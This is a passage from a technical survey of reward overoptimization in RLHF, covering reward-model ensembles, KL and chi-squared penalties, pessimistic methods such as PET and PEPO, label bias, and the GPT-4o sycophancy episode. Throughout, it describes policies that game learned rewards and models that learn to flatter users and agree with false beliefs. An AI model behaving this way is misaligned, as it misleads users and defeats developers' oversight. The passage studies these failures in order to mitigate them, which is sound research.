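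*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same limit in training. It rewarded a policy with the average judgement of four language models from different families, including the policy itself. Training was smoother than with one judge, but after an initial improvement, accuracy on GSM8K fell while the average reward kept rising. Evidently, judges with different developers and architectures can still make the same mistakes.

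### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Each model consists mostly of a large network that turns text into features, which a small final layer, or *head*, turns into a score. Several heads can share one network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes this design, which needs $M + kL$ parameters for $k$ models instead of $k(M+L)$, where $M$ is the size of the network and $L$ that of a head. The paper also describes an intermediate design, in which each model has its own head and its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared network.

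In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single 1.3-billion-parameter network three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. Policies trained on this score with PPO reached about the same gold reward as those trained with three separate reward models, and the shared network needed less memory and training time.

It isn't clear why such a small difference between members is enough. For fixed features, the logistic loss is convex, so heads that train on the same pairs for long enough should become nearly identical. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs for only one epoch, which may have preserved some of the random differences. Heads on a shared network also all miss whatever that network fails to represent, so they are probably even less diverse than models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model.

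*Weight averaging* combines the models themselves. One method, WARM, trains several reward models under different conditions, such as different learning rates, and averages their parameters into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. But the models usually have to start from the same pretrained network for the average to work, which rules out the kind of diversity that helped Eisenstein and colleagues most. Averaging also leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalize.

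Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the diversity inside one model. They copy certain layers of a language model into eight *experts*. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses among the other seven. After training on preference pairs, they merge the experts into a single set of layers by taking a weighted average:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 1-\alpha$$

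The always-active expert, $\Theta_0$, gets a fixed weight of $\alpha = 0.75$. A short training run on 1,000 preference pairs sets the other weights $g_e$. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged version took twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model but ran at the same speed. An ensemble of four separate models took four times as long to train and to run.

Fu and Xue had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies that PPO produced with each reward. These are the results for two versions of UMM-RM, which differ in how many routed experts were active during training:

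| Opponent | Four active experts: win / tie / lose | Six active experts: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of four models | 12% / 71% / 17% | 22% / 60% / 18% |
| Minimum | 27% / 63% / 10% | 28% / 60% / 12% |
| Variance penalty | 17% / 74% / 10% | 24% / 62% / 14% |

The version with four experts lost to the mean ensemble, and the version with six beat it only narrowly. Both did much better against the minimum, which suggests that the mean was the strongest of the three ensembles. These reward models learned from human preferences, so the result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues.

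UMM-RM did not eliminate overoptimization either, since the gold reward still declined after its peak. The reward models were also weak. On helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the ordinary model was right 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best version of UMM-RM was right 58% of the time. UMM-RM's advantage may not carry over to accurate reward models.

### Caution when selecting a response

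A developer can also apply caution without training the policy, by using a cautious score in best-of-n. Zou and colleagues do this in DARC. For several reward models, they use a soft version of the minimum:

$$-\frac1\gamma\log\left(\frac1J\sum_j e^{-\gamma v_j}\right)$$

where $v_j$ is a cautious score from model $j$. With $\gamma$ near zero this is the mean, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the minimum. Applied directly to the scores of responses A, B and C, it gives 1.6, 2.2 and 2.3 at $\gamma = 1$, so C wins narrowly.

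The most successful variant first finds the candidates whose cautious scores are close to the best, then picks the one whose score is least uncertain. On MT-Bench, this raised the average human rating from 7.56, for ordinary best-of-n, to 8.08. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the rating rose from 7.62 to 8.34. Picking the highest cautious score alone gave 7.84 overall, about the same as the best competing selection method (7.83). The second step therefore accounted for a little under half of the gain over best-of-n, but nearly all of the lead over the best competing method.

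These ratings provide little evidence about ensembles, because DARC normally estimates uncertainty by rewording a response and measuring how much one reward model's score changes. Zou and colleagues also tested a version with three reward models, but they used the same three models to evaluate the selected responses, which favours any method that optimizes those models' scores. They also point out that if a reward model overrates a certain format and the rewording preserves that format, the score stays high and looks reliable.

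### Choosing an ensemble and a rule

The mean score of four or five reward models is a sensible starting point. Building them on different pretrained models is better than training one model with five seeds, provided the alternatives are about equally accurate. Adding a much weaker model can do more harm than its diversity does good, especially if the minimum score is used instead of the mean, because that model's lowest scores can rule out good responses.

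The minimum or a variance penalty is worth trying if the reward models are small, the labels contain many random flips, or the policy will be optimized heavily against the reward. A developer can compare the rules on one fixed set of candidates, which takes little compute because each model scores each candidate only once. The developer needs verified answers or fresh human judgements for this comparison, since another reward model may share the ensemble's mistakes.

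Rising disagreement among the reward models during training is a reason to stop and inspect the responses. Because the models can also agree when the responses are bad, it helps to compare simple features, such as length, copying and the share of responses with lists, with those of the preferred responses in the training data. A jump from 8% to 50% in the share with lists is easy to see, even when every reward model gives the responses high scores.

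## Limiting how far the policy trusts the learned reward

A developer with only one reward model can still limit how much the policy gains from high scores that few labels support. The simplest way is to keep the policy close to its starting point. Other methods penalize rarely seen responses more heavily, or train the reward to be as low as it can be while still fitting the labels.

### How the best-fitting reward can fail

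Zhu and colleagues, whose pessimistic method lowers the scores of rare kinds of responses, prove that pessimism is sometimes necessary. They construct a problem in which the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many labels there are. On the same problem, the expected loss of the policy that maximizes the lowest plausible reward shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows.

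Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, each with a standard response whose reward is 0. A's true reward is 1 and B's is −1. A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, so its fitted reward is 1.00. Annotators compare B only four times, and it has a 6% chance of winning three or more. If it wins exactly three, its fitted reward is $\log 3 = 1.10$, so the best-fitting reward ranks B above A.

Subtracting two standard errors from each fitted reward lowers A's to 0.86 and B's, which is based on only four comparisons, to −1.21, so the pessimistic choice is A. This protection is more valuable when some labels are wrong. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, the chance that B comes out ahead rises from 6% to 14%.

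Zhu and colleagues work with rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. They take all the weights that fit the $n$ comparisons nearly as well as the best ones, and give each policy the lowest value that any of these weights assign to it:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; w\,\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\rVert$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the best-fitting weights, and $\bar\phi_\pi$ are the average features of the policy's responses. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared responses differed in each direction, and $w$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The vector $v$ holds the features of some common response. The method subtracts $v$ because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If every response in the data shares a feature, the comparisons can't determine how that feature affects the reward, and without $v$ the method would penalize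 all of those responses for having it.

With high probability, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\big\rVert$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can be. The last factor is the coverage condition. It involves only the *best* policy's responses, so the data need not cover bad ones. The reason is simple. If $\hat J$ never overstates a policy's value, then $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as its own score, which is at least as high as the score of $\pi^*$. The only possible loss is the amount by which $\hat J$ underrates $\pi^*$.

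The counterexample has four responses with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All comparisons but one are between the first two. The remaining one is between the second and the third, and the second wins it 27% of the time. When it does, the learned reward ranks the first two responses above the best one, because they share a feature that the others lack. A pessimistic objective avoids this mistake because the estimated value of that feature depends on a single label. It can still rate the fourth response highly, although no comparison includes it, because the fourth differs from the third exactly as the first differs from the second.

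A language model can write so many different responses that some kinds will have at most one label in any dataset, so it is reasonable to keep the misleading comparison at one label while $n$ grows.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better: if the coverage factor can be as large as $\Lambda$, every method has a loss of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. Their algorithm can't be used directly with neural networks, whose features change during training. As one substitute, they suggest penalizing the policy for moving away from the original policy.

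### What a KL penalty protects against

The KL penalty is that substitute, and nearly all training on learned rewards includes it. It works if the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, because responses unlike them are then improbable under that policy.

In the example of A and B, suppose the reference policy writes A 250 times as often as B, in proportion to the number of comparisons each appears in. After B's lucky wins, a policy trained with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ writes B about 1% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.01$ it writes B about 99% of the time. The reference policy writes B once in 251 responses, so the penalty for always writing B is only $\beta\log 251$, or about $5.5\beta$, which a small reward gap can outweigh when $\beta$ is small. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, as it might when another model produced the data, the KL penalty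 gives no protection against B.

How large should the allowed divergence $K$ be? The square-root law that Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed rewards helps to answer this. In its exact form, no method that learns from $M$ comparisons can improve the average reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. At most $2M$ responses appear in the comparisons, so about $2pM$ of them suit the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. They also construct a dataset that achieves nearly the same formula with $p\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $1+2pM$, by comparing every pair within a set of $\sqrt{2M}$ responses.

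They conclude that the KL budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify adding about 2.3 to the budget, or 1.2 if the lower formula is closer to the truth. The law is less useful for choosing the first budget, because the two formulas can give very different limits. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, they put the useful limit at 7.6 and 1.5. A developer would do better to find the best $K$ for one dataset from fresh human judgements and then use the law to adjust it as the data grow.

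Exceeding the budget does no harm in the model, because its learned reward assigns the average score to every response that nobody compared, and that is already a cautious estimate. Overoptimization in practice comes from reward models that give such responses higher scores.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues labeled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these pairs. They then selected the best of $n$ responses, for $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any $n$. For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The square root is therefore hard to confirm for that model, though growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fits far worse. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the square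 root fitted clearly better than the plain logarithm. They located each peak with the gold reward, so the experiment tests how the best possible gain grows, but not whether setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$ would achieve it.

Label noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model changes only the constant in this law, and this effect disappears as $M$ and $K$ go to infinity. In the experiments, 33.6% of the noisy labels differed from the clean ones, but the law still explained 95 to 96% of the variation.

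Aouad and colleagues did not study uniform flips, but we can roughly estimate their effect with the earlier rule that $M$ labels are worth about $M(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. Under this rule, a flip rate of 20% lowers the effective $\log M$ by 1.0 and a rate of 40% lowers it by 3.2, so a dataset with very noisy labels supports a noticeably smaller KL budget.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme scores are very rare under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when such scores are more common. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

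They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy produces responses with enormous scores slightly more often than the reference policy does. For example, if the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average learned reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy can get the same gain from errors above a million at a KL divergence of 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

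Such a policy behaves like the reference policy in nearly every response, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average stays close to the reference policy's. Lowering the reward's weight doesn't help, because the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any $\beta$. Selecting responses with very high scores also fails if $X$ is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, because the average true reward of the selected responses then approaches that of random ones.

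Light-tailed errors are less harmful, but only if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper bound. They also give a simple example of how this can fail without independence. In their example, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses of middling quality and are zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling responses with large errors, so selecting the highest-scoring responses does not increase the true reward.

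The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. On 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model were roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

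So heavy tails are a possible failure that nobody has yet observed in these models. Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured to errors that depend on the true reward. A developer can rule out heavy tails altogether by capping the reward, at the price of ignoring real differences beyond the cap. That price is high for something like a stock-trading agent, whose rare huge losses matter most. (The cap may be especially worthwhile with the corrected loss, which can push fitted gaps toward infinity.)

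### Chi-squared penalties

The example with A and B suggests a sharper penalty. If the reference policy writes a response with probability $q$, that response appears in the data roughly in proportion to $q$, and the variance of its estimated reward grows like $1/q$. The KL penalty grows only like $\log(1/q)$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore use the chi-squared divergence, which is, up to a constant factor,

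$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The expectation in this formula is also their measure of coverage, $C^\pi$. A policy that always writes B has a KL divergence of 5.5 from the reference policy but a chi-squared divergence of 250.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty changes the implicit reward from $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to

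$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy writes B about 3.5% of the time under the combined penalty, compared with 99% under the KL penalty alone.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of labels χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. The policy it learns is therefore competitive with the best policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference policy. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, so that guarantee is nearly useless for text. The guarantee for χPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and responses sampled from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can offer a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one policy if preferences don't follow any reward function.

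The same idea applies to best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n's loss can grow at least as fast as $0.17\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. The proof uses an example in which the reference policy gives one badly overrated response with a probability of about $3/n$. This response is too rare to affect the average error much, but $n$ samples include it 95% of the time. Sampling four times as many responses can therefore double the loss, even if $\epsilon$ stays the same.

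The paper's remedy, *inference-time pessimism*, chooses among the samples less greedily. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of a response with score $r$ by a weight proportional to $\max(0, r-\lambda)$, for some threshold $\lambda$. Above $\lambda$, this weight grows linearly with the score, so one inflated score can't dominate as easily as under the exponential weights of a KL penalty.

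### Letting an adversary choose the reward

A different approach leaves the reward model free to be wrong, but makes it wrong in the unfavourable direction. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives the reward to an adversary, who wants the policy to score badly but must also explain the labels. The policy maximizes

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

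where $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary logistic loss. A larger $\eta$ lets the adversary sacrifice more of the fit.

This looks expensive, but it reduces to a familiar training recipe. Swap the order of the two players, so that the policy responds to a known reward. Its best response is then the standard KL solution, for which

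$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} - r(x,y_0) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}$$

The adversary's problem becomes minimizing the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times $-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)$, the supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Many developers already add such a term to DPO for stability, and this derivation gives a reason for it.

The swap is the weak point of the guarantee, which Huang and colleagues prove can fail if the set of policies isn't convex, meaning that it doesn't contain every mixture of its members. The set of policies that a neural network can represent isn't convex.

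Wrong labels also affect the baseline, which is usually the preferred responses in the dataset. If annotators flip 20% of the labels, a fifth of the responses that the supervised loss trains the policy to imitate are the worse ones in their pairs.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the adversary but drop the KL term. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

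1. Sample $n$ responses to a prompt and take the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy.
3. Keep the logistic loss on the preference pairs low in the same update.

Scores that the labels don't support fall, while supported scores stay up because lowering them would raise the logistic loss. Using best-of-n in place of a fully trained policy avoids rerunning reinforcement learning every time the reward changes.

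With a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues ran PPO against both rewards, with and without a KL penalty. A larger model judged the results against human summaries:

| Reward | With KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) | Without: win rate (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapses and the one trained on PET's reward does not. This is good evidence that PET removes exploitable scores, but weak evidence that it produces better policies, since a policy trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty is only 0.6 points behind. The result also shows that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself.

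They compared several other methods from this section on the same task and on a version of the IMDb film-review task used to test the corrected loss:

| Method | Summaries, win rate | Film reviews, positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6% | 89.6% |
| Best of 64, ordinary reward | 32.0% | 90.7% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 34.0% | 93.5% |
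| χPO | 39.2% | 92.8% |
| PET, then PPO | 40.8% | 98.3% |

On summaries, four methods finished within two points of one another. PET had a clearer lead on film reviews, but optimizing the learned reward too far does little harm on that task. The two methods with the more elaborate theory, χPO and DPO with a supervised loss, did no better than plain DPO on average. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO because the original code was unavailable. They left out inference-time pessimism because they could generate only 64 samples per prompt, while the original experiments used 8,192.

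PET's guarantee resembles χPO's. The final policy is nearly as good as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, provided the model can represent the true reward. The bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. This factor is about 22,000 for $R = 5$, so the theorem shows how the loss falls with more data but can't be used to determine how much data is enough. The guarantee also doesn't cover the policy in the last column of the first table, which PPO trained to a KL divergence of 114, compared with about 3 for best-of-64.

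### When another model wrote the data

Both χPO and the supervised loss require knowing the distribution that the responses came from. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4, so a developer can't compute how probable each response was. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using an ensemble of policies. The method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO policy on each, using small adapters on one shared network and a slightly relaxed loss. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any policy in the ensemble gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

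Without that correction, if three members give response B probabilities of 60%, 50% and 2%, and response A the rest, the lowest probabilities are 40% for A and 2% for B. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these make the final policy write B about 5% of the time, compared with 37% if the members were averaged. To sample from the final policy, the system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability this member gives it. The system accepts 42% of draws in this example, and sampling takes longer when the members disagree more. A faster version applies the minimum to each token.

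Splitting the data among the ensemble members helps when labels are wrong, because a single flipped label can affect only one member. If the flip raises that member's score for a bad response, the other members' low scores still block the response. But if the flip lowers its score for a good response, that one low score is enough to block it.

Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO improved for the first few epochs and then declined considerably. Stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select its best version. PEPO improved and then levelled off, with two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama-3.1-8B. At each method's best epoch, the win rates were:

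| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B) | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so PEPO's lead is probably real, at least for data that other models wrote.

PEPO's theory is less realistic than its experiments. The theory treats every possible response as a separate item with its own reward, and the ensemble size it requires grows with the logarithm of their number. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that means more than 7,500 members. The experiments used two or three, and with the 7-billion-parameter models, adding members made the results worse because each had less data to learn from.

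### Bayesian reward models

All of these methods need some way to tell which rewards are plausible. A Bayesian reward model answers directly, with a probability distribution over rewards. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build one from factors that can't be negative:

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top\Phi, \qquad \theta \ge 0,\quad \Phi \ge 0$$

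The vector $\theta$ describes how strongly each factor is present in a response, and $\Phi$ holds the value of each factor across all responses. Both are random: the spread of $\theta$ represents ambiguity in the individual judgement, and the spread of $\Phi$ represents ignorance about what people value. The prior distributions favour values near zero, so a response should activate few factors and few factors should matter.

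Computing the exact distribution is infeasible, so a language model predicts an approximate one for each response. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the labels minus a penalty for departing from the priors. A factor that explains only a few labels raises that average by less than its penalty, so it shrinks toward zero. This should reduce the influence of scattered wrong labels.

Duan and colleagues report that the model reduces overoptimization and is more robust to unfamiliar data than strong alternatives. They also hope it will remove biases toward length and style, which seems optimistic. If most annotators favour padded answers, a length factor explains many of the labels, so the penalty won't easily remove it. A developer who optimizes the mean of the reward distribution is also still trusting the best guess. To be pessimistic, they have to optimize a value below the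 mean.

### When caution fails

None of the experiments with PET or PEPO added wrong labels, so we have to infer how well these methods handle them mostly from the methods' assumptions.

The first assumption is that the data cover good responses. Pessimism helps the policy find the best response that the data support, so if the data contain nothing good, the policy can do no better than stay near the reference policy. In the guarantee for χPO, the loss grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{C^\pi/N}$ for $N$ pairs, so matching a policy with a coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ of 250 takes 250 times as many pairs as matching the reference policy. No penalty can make up for poor coverage, but new labels can, especially on pairs that differ in ways the existing pairs rarely do. Zhu and colleagues' matrix $\Sigma$ shows which differences are rare.

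Wrong labels can violate the second assumption, that the true reward is among the plausible ones. Suppose a response is 4 points worse than the standard one, annotators compare the two 1,000 times, and 20% of the labels flip at random. The ordinary loss fits a gap of −1.32, and two standard errors either way give a range from −1.47 to −1.16. Even the "lowest plausible" reward is 2.5 points too high, and more labels only narrow the range around the wrong value. For random flips, a developer can correct this by fitting the reward with the corrected loss or the noisy likelihood before applying pessimism, and by widening the range to account for uncertainty in the flip rate. If the labels share a bias, neither loss corrects the range.

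Too much caution can keep the policy from choosing a better response. Suppose a response has a true reward of 2, twice that of A. If the method subtracts two standard errors, the policy keeps writing A until the better response has had about 30 comparisons, when its score typically exceeds A's 0.86. Subtracting four standard errors raises the requirement to about 90 comparisons. In the PET experiment, adding a KL penalty to a reward that was already pessimistic lowered the win rate by nearly 5 points.

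It therefore makes sense to start with one safeguard, usually the KL penalty, and loosen it in steps while people judge samples from each policy. If quality peaks early and then falls, a chi-squared penalty or PET is worth trying. If quality is still rising at the loosest setting, more caution would only limit improvement.

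## When labels are wrong in the same direction, or people really differ

All the corrections so far rely on right labels outnumbering wrong ones on each kind of pair. If most annotators make the same mistake, a correction for random flips can make the reward model assign an even higher probability to the wrong answer.

### A tenth of the pairs with mostly wrong labels

Suppose that in 10% of pairs the user has stated a mistaken belief. One response corrects it and the other agrees with it. Error-free judges would always prefer the correction, but 80% of the actual labels favour agreement. In the remaining pairs one response is also always better, and annotators flip 10% of the labels at random. The average flip rate is

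$$0.1\times 0.8 + 0.9\times 0.1 = 17\%$$

A developer who relabels a random sample finds this 17% and uses it in the loss. The table below shows the preferences each loss fits with unlimited labels. The last column shows how often a policy that agreed with mistaken beliefs 20% of the time before training agrees with them after training with a KL coefficient of 1.

| Loss | Fitted preference for the correction | Fitted preference for the better response in other pairs | Policy agrees with the mistaken belief |
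|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.17 | 30% | 76% | 37% |
| Corrected, ε = 0.17 | 5% | 100% | 84% |

The correcting response wins 20% of its comparisons. Random flips alone would produce 17% under the corrected loss, so the loss discounts most of those wins as mistakes and fits a win rate of $(0.20-0.17)/(1-0.34)$, or about 0.05. The noisy likelihood has the same target win rate. Smoothing moves the 20% toward an even split, which is the right direction here, but the wrong response still comes out ahead.

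With the right flip rate for these pairs, 80%, the same formula gives $(0.20-0.80)/(1-1.60) = 1$, which is correct. So the developer needs to know where the errors are, not just the average flip rate. In a relabelled sample of 300 pairs, the experts would reverse about 51 labels, and 24 of those would come from the 30 pairs affected by the mistaken belief. Anyone who reads the reversed pairs has a good chance of noticing how many involve that belief.

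Pessimism doesn't help here, because reward models trained on these labels all learn to favour agreement, whatever their seeds or pretraining, and the models in an ensemble therefore disagree little. Subtracting two standard errors would cancel the agreeing response's lead if it had appeared in only a dozen comparisons, but after 1,000 comparisons it only lowers the lead from 1.39 to 1.23. Testing on held-out labels with the same bias also favours the wrong model, since a model that shares the bias matches 89% of them and one that is right about every pair matches 83%.

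### Agreement, length and confident wording in real labels

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for one such bias, a preference for responses that agree with the user, in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers; and Community Alignment, whose annotators live in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

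| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall lean is modest, and much of it is probably legitimate, since agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. The lean is larger and harder to justify for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. There, the more agreeable response won roughly three quarters of the pairs in which one response was more agreeable, assuming the two were equally agreeable in about half of all pairs, as in Chatbot Arena as a whole. That is close to the 80% in the example above, but the slice may hold little more than 100 pairs, so the figure could be off by more than 10 points. On the same kind of claim, Community Alignment leans slightly the other way. High stakes increase the lean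 from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but reduce it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The bias evidently depends on who the labelers are and what they think they are judging.

The preference for length also looks mild in ordinary data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones. Experts' choices also track surface features. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length and other surface features predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than those ratings did. But the surface features included the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and a complete answer may well be the better one, so this comparison overstates the bias.

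Evidence on confident wording is more indirect, because *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured whether people accepted an AI partner's answers, not which of two answers they preferred. When the system mistakenly hedged on correct answers, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Across all correct answers, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was not statistically significant. If annotators react the same way, their labels train a model to express less uncertainty than it has.

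Reward models can exaggerate patterns in their training labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one of two responses had list-like formatting, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then had a language model rewrite answers to add a single feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and compared people's choices between the versions with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data. On average, the added feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

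Lists were an exception. The reward models scored lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The preference for lists is therefore hard to call an error in the labels, at least on the short questions in this test.

### What optimization does with a bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large bias in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that weak optimization makes a policy agree with a false belief more often if the learned reward is higher on average for responses that agree with the belief than for responses that correct it. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average, so a few high-scoring responses that agree can be enough to increase agreement.

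The average reward depends on the log-odds of each comparison, so counting how often annotators choose the agreeing response can give the wrong sign. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. Annotators then choose the agreeing response in 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, which average slightly below zero, so the average reward is higher for correcting.

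Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection made the chosen answer more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Biased labels could cause the higher scores for agreement, but so could a reward model's inability to identify the right answer.

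In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, offline evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tested the model liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off.

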